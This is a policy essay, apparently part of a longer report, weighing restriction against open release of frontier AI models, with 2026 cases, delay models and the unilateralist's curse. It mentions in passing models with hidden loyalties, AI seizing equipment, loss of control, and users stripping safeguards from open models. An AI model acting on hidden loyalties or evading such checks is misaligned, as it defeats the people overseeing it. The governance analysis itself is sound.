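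The company apologised the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company promised to tell users whenever it passed such a request to Opus 4.8. It kept the limit itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

Anthropic's gain depends on how much better its best model is at AI research than the model it offers to others. If the better model makes research 20% faster, a company with sole use of it would gain about 13 days over nine weeks, and more than ten weeks over a year. A lasting limit on one kind of work can therefore matter more than a short delay in releasing the whole model. Companies with equally good models would lose little, so the limit mainly affects universities, start-ups and smaller developers, including those who publish open weights.

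In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety rules. It sold the model widely but made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests, and let only a small group of testers use the full capabilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

### A testing framework nobody can read

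On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, then design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing.

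On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned a general release. It limited the release at the government's request and said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm Stratfor. The administration cleared the general release on 8 July, 12 days later.

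Commentators on the right and left concluded that the programme was a de facto licensing regime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it that on the day of the preview. Adam Conner later argued the same in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He wrote that after the order against Anthropic, every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request.

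The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who may see it. It was also unclear whether a developer may share a covered model with foreign governments. Because the cyber test is classified, outsiders cannot tell what score would cause a delay.

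Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. He has no evidence that they have done this, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, and without published criteria nobody can rule out that it influenced the June order.

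The arrangement differs from the licensing debated in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards backed by law, but the government had no licensing law or public standard when it delayed models in 2026. The first companies to face delays were Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas Howard had feared that large companies would use licences to keep out competitors. His fear of privileged access was closer to what happened, since organisations on approved lists got Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 before anyone else. Unwritten rules may also favour large companies in the long run, because a start-up without contacts in Washington cannot easily find out what officials want.

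How the framework treats Chinese open-weight models is also unclear. It relies on developers bringing their unreleased models to the US government, which a Chinese company has little reason to do. American officials can test its model once the weights are public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then they cannot delay the release. If the framework delays only American models, it narrows the gap between the models Americans can buy and the open-weight models anyone can download. If open-weight models lag by four months, a 12-day delay removes a tenth of that gap and a two-month delay removes half.

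### Moves against Chinese open-weight models

US restrictions on Chinese models have so far applied mainly to the government's own computers. The Department of Homeland Security has barred DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal agencies. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed broader restrictions. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, their report's 12 recommendations include a ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work. They also want operators of critical infrastructure to remove such models from sensitive functions.

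The chairmen also recommend standards for identifying where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. Customers often cannot tell which models a product uses. Anysphere, for example, built the main model of its programming tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. The committees admitted that the extent of such use is hard to track.

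The seven-month investigation did not establish that the examined companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. The chairmen based their case on future risks, dependence on China and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had warned in September of large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies. If Chinese developers keep up through distillation, the theft harms American companies but doesn't make the resulting models more dangerous to the people who run them.

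The chairmen do not oppose open weights as such. They found that American open-weight models could not match Chinese ones on price and performance, and called for a national effort to build better ones. The Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers on 2 December to keep open-weight models available because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members, software companies, benefit from those lower costs. None of the committees' proposals had become law when the report came out.

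### Banning a file that people already have

The government can enforce rules on its own agencies and contractors, because it can inspect their systems and stop paying them. Large companies would probably obey a wider ban too, since a lawsuit or a whistleblower could expose them. Officials could also order hosting sites and cloud companies in the United States to stop offering a model. These measures would reduce casual use, especially of the largest models.

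Restrictions would not remove existing copies. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights fit on a single two-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer them in about three and a half hours. Sites outside the United States could keep distributing them. A user can also retrain a model, rename it and offer it through an application. An inspector may then have trouble proving where the model came from, since a bill of materials helps only if the supplier fills it in honestly.

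The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption software as a munition. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his program PGP spread abroad over the internet, but dropped the case in 1996 and had greatly relaxed the rules by 2000. The largest AI models differ in needing expensive hardware, which is easier to control than a file. But a ban would still mostly restrict law-abiding users, including the people who defend networks, while criminals and foreign intelligence services kept their copies. It might also be challenged under the First Amendment, because it is unsettled whether publishing weights counts as protected speech.

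Governments have more influence over models that do not exist yet, because developers need chips to train them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Lawmakers were also trying to add chip controls to the year-end defence bill. Such controls could slow the next Chinese open-weight model, but they have no effect on models already released.

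### What the restrictions achieved

Most of the restrictions on general use ended within months:

| Model | Who restricted it | Time until public access | How the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | About nine months | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| LLaMA | Meta | About a week | Somebody leaked the weights |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Nine weeks | Anthropic released a version with safeguards |
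| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 18 days | The department accepted new safeguards and promises |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 12 days | The administration approved the release |

The limits on dangerous abilities lasted longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a later public model for 20% less than its predecessor. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, when the company introduced Mythos 5.1, the successor to the version without cyber safeguards, it still restricted access to a small set of vetted organisations. For computer security, then, the restriction now applies to some uses of the model rather than the whole model, and it may last indefinitely. None of the 2026 cases gave the public weights to download, so access became wider but not open as defined here.

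Outsiders quickly caught up with the older models by retraining GPT-2 and leaking LLaMA. They had not caught up with Mythos Preview by July, when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3. Open-weight models usually trail the leading models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. At that pace, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this capable within six to 12 months. The July tests were too early to show which forecast was better.

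The companies that controlled access benefited from it. Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while limiting what others did with it, and it began drafting an industry standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A standard written by the largest companies may favor them over their competitors. These advantages do not amount to lasting dominance, because OpenAI still had comparable models, Anthropic's customers could protest or leave, and a government department could shut down Anthropic's product overnight.

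It is harder to say whether the restrictions prevented a disaster. The delay of Mythos Preview let defenders repair real flaws, some of which criminals would probably have found with the same model. But nobody can count the attacks that did not happen or say how bad they would have been. There is much less reason to think that suspending Fable 5 prevented any harm, if weaker models really could do the same things. The suspension also took away a tool that defenders were using.

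The quick end of these restrictions is also weak evidence about how long a secret one would last, which matters for the fear of concentrated power. The companies in these cases had announced their models and wanted to sell them, so they had a reason to open access as soon as they could. A government or company that wanted to dominate others would keep its model secret and have no such reason.

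## Can power be spread without releasing every model?

In each of the 2026 cases, a company or a government official decided who could use a capable model, and the public had no say. That June, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the academic researchers Asawa and Gonzalez objected to how people were taking sides over such decisions. They described one camp that wants to confine frontier models to a few closely regulated laboratories. The other camp sees the resulting concentration of power as the greatest existential risk and wants open weights to offset it. Asawa and Gonzalez thought both camps' fears were legitimate but found neither remedy adequate.

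If a few laboratories have all the expertise, officials must take advice from the companies they regulate. But nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded model, so a government that had just restricted Mythos would be unlikely to accept an equally capable open model. Releasing weaker models openly would be safer but would leave the leading companies as powerful as before. Asawa and Gonzalez therefore want new institutions "between secrecy and unrestricted release". Konwinski, who calls the companies' hold on leading research a "permissioned frontier", also rejects unconditional openness. He commented on a draft of Asawa and Gonzalez's essay, so the two essays are not independent.

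Developers already offer several levels of access to their models, so the choice is not simply between releasing every model and keeping them all closed. It is harder to show that any of these options spreads power instead of handing it to a new gatekeeper.

### Use, development, profits and decisions

AI companies often say they want to "democratise" AI, but they mean different things by it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated four:

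- Use: more people can benefit from AI tools.
- Development: more people can help to design, adapt and test models.
- Profits: the money that AI earns reaches more people.
- Governance: the people whom AI affects have a say in how others build, use and share it.

Open weights directly serve the first two, though they are only a start for development. Building BLOOM, an open language model that works in 46 languages, took more than 1,000 volunteers, a year of coordination by Hugging Face and money from the French government.

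Open weights lower prices, but they don't give people a share of what chip makers and cloud companies earn. Seger and colleagues discuss sharing profits through taxes and a "Windfall Clause", under which an AI company promises to donate part of its profits once they exceed, for example, 1% of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company earns today, so the clause would take effect only if AI made a company extraordinarily profitable.

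Open weights do not give the public a voice in decisions either. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI, defended open release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of the most powerful technology. Seger and colleagues point out that he did not say who should make such an important decision. When a company publishes a model's weights, its managers decide for everyone, and voters cannot reverse that decision.

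Seger and colleagues conclude that democratising the governance of AI takes precedence over democratising its use, development or profits, because the public might choose to restrict some models, as it restricts some medicines. It could still share the benefits of those models. For example, an AI that designs drugs can also design poisons, so the public might limit access to the few researchers who need it, while everyone could take the medicines they develop.

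This argument assumes that somebody has to follow the public's decision. One method Seger and colleagues describe is an assembly of randomly selected citizens who hear from experts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) mentions early experiments by Meta and Anthropic and proposes milestones for judging how democratic such processes are. But a company that organises a consultation can ignore the result unless a law or contract prevents it.

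### Testing before release

One option is to require every capable model, open or closed, to pass a test before release. If a model exceeded a set level of danger, the developer could release it only with safeguards, or not at all. Testers would first have to remove an open model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues would match the effort to the marginal risk, so a release that surpassed the best closed models would get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Developers would also retest a model after any important change, including a change in how they release it.

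Such tests address misuse by the public, but they don't cover models that a company or army never releases, and those models matter most to people who fear concentrated power. The tests may also come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Whoever sets the pass mark gains considerable power, and the science leaves room for discretion. Zhang reports that on one of OpenAI's biological tests, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, and the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score. When scores are that close, a slightly different pass mark could block one company's model and allow its rival's.

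Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported in June 2026 that Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill to require it for frontier models. Many supporters of open weights oppose laws that could stop an open release. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a bill can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. He is right that a test is not a safeguard if no model can fail it. But a law could reduce the danger without stopping a release, for example by requiring companies that sell DNA to screen their orders.

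### Releasing after a delay

A developer could instead give a model to trusted defenders first and publish the weights once they have had time to prepare. This goes further than Project Glasswing, which led to a hosted model with safeguards. Commey (2026) calculated in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that such a head start is useful only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers steal, copy or buy a comparable model.

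Let *D* be the average time defenders need, *S* the average time attackers need to find a substitute, and *T* the length of the delay. Commey assumes that the chance of finishing in the next month does not depend on how long someone has already been trying. The probability that defenders finish in time is then

*S* / (*S* + *D*) × (1 − e^(−*T*(1/*D* + 1/*S*))).

| Defenders need on average | Attackers need on average | 2-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
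|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 42% | 63% | 67% |
| 3 months | 24 months | 47% | 80% | 88% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 15% | 35% | 52% |

If attackers need six months, defenders who need three months do better with a two-month delay than defenders who need 12 months do with a 12-month delay. These times are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a long delay cannot make up for slow defenders.

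A delay may also hold back legitimate users more than dangerous ones. Suppose a foreign spy agency needs six months on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and a small hospital needs two years. After a year of restriction, the agency has an 86% chance of having found one and the hospital 39%. Immediate release would have raised the agency's chance of access by 14 percentage points and the hospital's by 61. But it would also have given full access to an amateur criminal who had no other source, so the comparison doesn't show that release is better.

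Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, delayed release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one. The results support Asawa and Gonzalez in that a middle course can beat both extremes, but they don't establish which policy is best in reality.

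The benefit depends on how people use the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the period before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She suggests using it to prepare the operators of critical infrastructure and to build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software. Early access is also a commercial advantage, which gives new power to whoever chooses the first recipients. Willison quotes Dean Ball's objection that nobody will build $100 billion data centres to serve only the companies a government approves.

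### Hosted access with a right of appeal

Some models may be too dangerous to release even after a delay. The provider of such a model could keep the weights but give up some of its freedom to choose users. It would publish its criteria for access, explain each refusal, and let an outside body hear appeals. A vaccine laboratory could then get the capabilities it needs without knowing anyone at the company.

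Existing programmes fall well short of this. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics access to frontier AI. Nine had explicit eligibility criteria, but six did not state how long access would last. In eight or nine, the public terms did not clearly let a winner start the intended research without a university's approval.

American law would not guarantee an appeal to researchers who are denied access to a model. The constitutional right to due process binds the government, not private companies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that even when people challenge the government, they must show that they had a legitimate entitlement to what they lost. When a Wisconsin university did not renew David Roth's one-year teaching contract, the Constitution did not require it to give him a hearing. A researcher who only hopes for access is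 in a similar position, so legislators would have to create an entitlement to access.

Commey suggests two arrangements for people who respond to cyberattacks. A provider could offer an emergency mode that lifts its safeguards for responders it has already identified, with secure logs and a later review. Or responders could keep a vetted model on their own machines without publishing it, so that no provider could cut them off during an attack.

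Hosted access makes misuse harder, but it leaves the provider ahead of everyone else and able to read users' requests. An appeals body would limit the provider's discretion, but the officials who appointed its members would gain influence over who gets access.

### A research commons

Konwinski, like Asawa and Gonzalez, mostly looks to public-interest institutions that work at the frontier. Konwinski wants a "research commons", funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that gives scientists from many institutions large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. Asawa and Gonzalez also want such institutions to train independent experts to advise governments. The institutions would not have to publish every model. Asawa and Gonzalez compare them to the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for sharing what they know.

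A commons would make governments and scientists less dependent on what companies choose to tell them. For example, outsiders could check a company's warning that a rival's model is dangerous. But a commons would not stop the companies from staying ahead. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match their budgets, and hopes that scarcity will lead to better methods. If the commons published those methods, the companies could use them too, on far more chips.

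Current public projects are small. The research institute Ai2 announced in *Open by design* (2026) that computing systems funded by a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia were coming into operation. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. If one costs $2 billion, the award would cover less than 8% of it. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European Union's supercomputing body, announced a competition that will pay for one project to train a frontier model. Anastasia Stasenko, who heads the AI company Pleias, warns in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that wanting such an alternative "does not make it buildable".

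Asawa and Gonzalez admit that today's frontier laboratories started with similar aims, then added profit-making arms because research cost so much. They hope permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists would keep this from happening again. Those funders would then decide who gets computing power, and a government could cut off researchers who criticise it. Konwinski also has interests of his own, as a co-founder of the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity. Heath (2026) reports in *The fight to keep AI research in the open* that Konwinski is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, which he also co-founded.

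### Building defences first

A society can also make dangerous abilities less useful to attackers. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who helped create the Ethereum blockchain, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up protective technologies and to prefer those that don't give more power to a central authority.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Cities test their sewage for new diseases, pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends because buildings filter their air and 60% of people wear masks or stay home when their devices warn them to. As a rough check, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of infected people then infect no one, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out.

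These defences work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none at all. Buterin thinks they also protect against tyranny, because where attack is easy, someone can present himself as the protector and take charge permanently. Good defences would weaken the case for the constant surveillance Bostrom described.

Defensive technologies take time to build. The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence could arrive within about six years, too soon to rely on defence alone. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he also considered the possibility that a sudden discovery would let one developer find every further improvement first and "take over everything". Air filters would not help against that developer or against an automated army.

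Buterin therefore considers rules as well. He would start with legal liability, perhaps extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. If that were not enough, he would create the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every device or none, so no government could exempt its army.

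Any one of the three bodies could then halt most of the world's AI. But none could favour an ally, so this power would be less useful to a would-be ruler than the power to grant licences, unless he had a secret stock of hardware without the lock. Buterin sees the scheme as temporary, because he expects that anything a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later.

### Checks on the people in charge

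A president or chief executive who already controls the best model can avoid most of these measures. Buterin expects governments to exempt their armed forces from safety rules by default. Protecting against an army that obeys one person, or a model with a hidden loyalty, requires checks on insiders. A company could require several people to approve sensitive uses of its strongest model, keep records that no executive can delete, and let outsiders look for hidden loyalties. A legislature could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders and forbid any official to change its instructions alone.

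Requiring several approvers helps only if they are independent. If each of three people has a 10% chance of joining a plot, and they decide independently, the chance that all three join is 0.1%. If the leader of the plot appoints all three, the chance could be close to 100%.

Inspectors also need to see the model that insiders use. *Model access for third parties*, an online essay, suggests that things would probably go better if the public had access similar to insiders', partly because this would help limit concentrated power. Such access would remove the insiders' secret lead, but it could also give everyone dangerous abilities. The essay's author is "a little worried" about giving governments access to the best internal models, with good reason, since an inspector who can use a secret model can also misuse it. Checks on leaders also don't stop a criminal who has downloaded an open model.

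### Howard's rule for the leading laboratory

On 10 June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, Jeremy Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that nobody would gain a dangerous advantage. He was protesting against Anthropic's limit on customers' frontier research. Howard did not want to slow AI's self-improvement himself, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should restrict itself first.

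This is a fair challenge to Anthropic, but the frontier could still advance under the rule. Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 100 and laboratory B's scores 95. B uses A's model in its research and trains a model that scores 105. B may not use its new model for frontier research, but A may use it to overtake B again. Because neither could easily pull far ahead, the rule would do more to prevent concentrated power than to slow AI down.

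A laboratory could avoid the rule by keeping its best model secret or making it score badly. An inspector would therefore have to rank the models and check how companies use them internally, which would give the inspector power over the whole industry. Giving everyone the top model would also increase the risk of misuse unless access came with safeguards. Howard does not say in the text whether "access" means downloadable weights. If it means a hosted service, the leading laboratory could still withdraw it.

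### Who guards the gate?

Defenders of full openness have a strong reply to all these schemes. Any gate gives somebody the power to decide who passes, and people who want to dominate others will try to take over that role. If a gate had a 3% chance of capture each year, the chance of capture within 20 years would be 46%. Access that can be withdrawn also doesn't protect anyone from whoever can withdraw it, and a published right of appeal doesn't make a dissident safer if the government she opposes appoints the judges.

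Governments try to protect their own access to AI. Commey describes a US national security memorandum of June 2026 that directs agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing systems the agencies rely on. Transformer mentions that foreign leaders at the G7 reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee themselves access to advanced models. Citizens have the same reason to want access that nobody can take away, but they have much less bargaining power.

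This is a good argument for ensuring that everyone can keep some capable model, but not for releasing every model. A government could test or delay the most dangerous releases and still protect people's right to download, run and alter models whose abilities are already widespread. Hospitals and dissidents would then have a fallback that no provider could switch off, though it would not protect them from a group with a much better model. But even with full openness, somebody would still own the chips and decide whether to publish the next model.

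## Which mistake would be harder to undo, releasing or restricting?

Whoever decides on releasing a capable model, whether a company, a regulator or a citizens' assembly, will sometimes get it wrong. They may release a model that turns out to be dangerous, or withhold one that people needed to keep a powerful group in check. If only one of these errors can be corrected later, that is a good reason to risk that one. Both sides argue this way, but they disagree about which error can be corrected.

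Howard quotes Anderljung and colleagues' advice to avoid open-sourcing potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". The word "until" implies that the restriction is temporary. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that an uncontrolled release, by contrast, is "entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. Howard thinks the reverse, that the effects of licensing may be impossible to undo.

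Some sources acknowledge part of the opposing concern. The letter that Microsoft published admits that a release is hard to reverse, but it does not discuss lasting dominance. Amodei most fears permanent military superiority, but he does not attribute it to closed weights. Each can therefore still treat one mistake as the main danger.

### What people could still correct

A developer who regrets releasing a model cannot recall it, though they can withhold the next one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, mentions that users have deliberately removed every safeguard from thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face.

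A released model can't be recalled, but it may become less dangerous over time. Anyone can still download GPT-2, and few people worry about it. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as defenders fix those flaws. A model that helps someone make a pathogen stays dangerous until there are good defences against that pathogen, and any deaths before then can't be undone. How much the irreversibility of a release matters therefore depends on what attackers can do before defenders catch up.

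Keeping the weights private does not rule out this error either, because someone may steal them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of such theft by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some of the protections needed would take years to build. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, while most defenders would still have no access to the model.

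Governments have lifted restrictions before, such as the order against Claude Fable 5, which lasted only 18 days. Bad restrictions can last much longer when somebody profits from them. Howard cites a comparison with leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for decades although less harmful ways to prevent engine knocking existed. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI, compares Amodei's position to an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic script. NDTV notes that historians question some accounts of that ban, and that the sultan authorised a press in 1727.

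Both harmful policies lasted a long time, but both ended. Legislators could outlaw leaded petrol because its makers still had to obey the law. A sultan answered to fewer people, but he could change his mind and would eventually die. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* calls death a natural brake on entrenched power, and one that AI could remove.

A government can therefore restrict a model now and release it later only while the people with the best AI are still accountable to someone else. Parliament may keep the legal right to repeal a restriction, but that right is of little use if those people can safely ignore parliament.

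An invented example shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it is worth 1 unit if it is harmless and −10 if it is dangerous, so publishing it immediately is worth 0.8 − 2, or −1.2 units on average. If a year of tests would reveal which it is, and the delay loses a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. But suppose those who hold the model might use that year to entrench themselves permanently, an outcome also worth −10. Waiting is then better than publishing immediately only if the chance of entrenchment is below about 18%.

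### The unilateralist's curse

A restriction also fails if a single developer publishes a comparable model, even if every other developer correctly withholds theirs. Suppose that ten developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one model is released is about 65%.

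Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. The same calculation used for independent attackers gives 27% for three such developers and 96% for thirty.

The unilateralist's curse can occur even when nobody is selfish or reckless. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one person, Thomas Austin, to think that a few would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. People's judgements may be right on average, but the most optimistic person determines the result, just as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win an auction. The curse is worse when the act is irreversible, because others cannot correct the mistake.

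Developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are not independent. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be only 10%.

A developer can also take the unilateralist's curse into account. If nine others have held back a similar model, the tenth should ask what they might have noticed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in one simple mathematical model, four well-meaning agents do best if each acts only when the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in its estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that whether the curse affects collective action depends on what the agents are like.

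The Chinese company DeepSeek adopted a more cautious policy in December 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. DeepSeek will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. If a model trails the best open models in these areas, DeepSeek may publish its weights after standard checks. A model that matches or surpasses them needs a further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the best closed models in even one of these areas, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights.

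This reduces the chance that DeepSeek misjudges a release. But the two lower levels depend on what other developers have already published, so a release by one optimistic competitor can make it easier for DeepSeek to release a model too. DeepSeek also still judges its own models, and the Centre for Future Generations points out that developers have no shared standards for release decisions.

A national law could set a standard for every developer in one country, but Bostrom and colleagues observe that the same problem then arises between countries, because the most optimistic government is the most likely to permit a release. In Anthropic's July post, Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global and include China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping's speech that month endorsed openness but also called for "security and controllability".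 Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

One objection to the whole argument is that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who acted alone, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that successes may simply be more memorable than failures. The historical record also contains only acts that humanity survived, so it is good evidence about leaks and scientific heresies but much weaker evidence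 about an act that could end in extinction.

### The error nobody else can correct

A single decision-maker would remove the curse, reducing the chance of a dangerous release in the example from 65% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a rule under which the tallest person decides for everyone, but they note that it gives no protection against that person's own errors.

Withholding a useful model is also an error. The table compares four ways of deciding, again with ten developers who each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong about any model:

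| Who decides | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Every developer has a veto | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| One developer decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |

The tiny figures assume that errors are independent, and would be much larger in practice. But the table shows that vetoes have a curse too, because the most pessimistic person determines the result. Buterin's scheme for weekly authorisations has this weakness, since any one of three bodies could halt most of the world's AI.

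One central authority is a weaker compromise than it looks in the table, because it has to make many decisions. If it makes ten, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong. When it wrongly withholds a model, no other developer may supply one. If somebody captures the authority, its errors stop being random and favour whoever controls it. For this reason, Howard feared that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Konwinski makes a similar point about the leading laboratories. He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", although he thinks many of the laboratories' leaders are thoughtful people.

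Voting does best in the table because one mistaken or corrupt member cannot change the result alone. It works only if members judge independently and developers accept the result. If a developer or country intends to publish regardless of the vote, the original problem returns.

### A break-even comparison

The earlier formula for the value of a release gave lock-in the same weight as any other existential catastrophe. This one lets the weights differ:

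- *L*₀ is the chance of lock-in if the most capable models stay restricted, and *L*₁ is the chance if they are open.
- *C*₀ is the chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse or loss of control if those models stay restricted, and *C*₁ is the chance if they are open.
- *w* is how bad lock-in is compared with that catastrophe. If *w* is 1, they are equally bad, and if *w* is 0.5, lock-in is half as bad.

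The expected loss is *w* × *L*₀ + *C*₀ under restriction and *w* × *L*₁ + *C*₁ under openness. Leaving aside ordinary benefits such as lower prices, openness is better when

*w* × (*L*₀ − *L*₁) > *C*₁ − *C*₀.

The left side is the protection that openness gives against lock-in, and the right side is the danger that it adds.

Suppose that *L*₀ is 5%, *L*₁ is 3% and *w* is 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The left side is then 0.5 × 2, or 1 percentage point. Openness is better if it adds 0.5 points to the chance of the other catastrophe, but restriction is better if openness adds 2 points. That difference of 1.5 points reverses the conclusion, and forecasters disagree about such risks by far more.

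Either side of the formula could also be negative. According to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Guillaume Princen of Anthropic said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation answered that both kinds of model have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. No definition can settle this, because open weights remove a developer's control, but *C*₁ could still be lower than *C*₀ if defenders gained enough from having them. Restriction could also raise *C*₀ by giving more revenue to the companies that train the most dangerous models. Likewise, *L*₁ could exceed *L*₀ if Ball is right that open weights would leave the state as the only developer able to pay for frontier models.

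### What each side assumes

| | Power | Access | Harm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders of openness | A few holders of the best AI could gain lasting dominance, so *L*₀ is high | Public access would prevent much of this, so *L*₁ is far lower | Release adds little danger or helps defenders more, so *C*₁ − *C*₀ is small or negative | Release |
| Advocates of restriction | Lasting dominance is possible, but it would come from armies, chips or secret models | Published weights would hardly change this, so *L*₁ is close to *L*₀ | A few attackers or a faulty model could do irreparable harm, so *C*₁ − *C*₀ is large | Restrict the dangerous models |
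| Sceptics | Lasting dominance through AI is very unlikely, so *L*₀ and *L*₁ are near zero | Access affects prices, research and competition, but not humanity's survival | An existential catastrophe is very unlikely either way, so *C*₀ and *C*₁ are near zero | Weigh ordinary costs and benefits |

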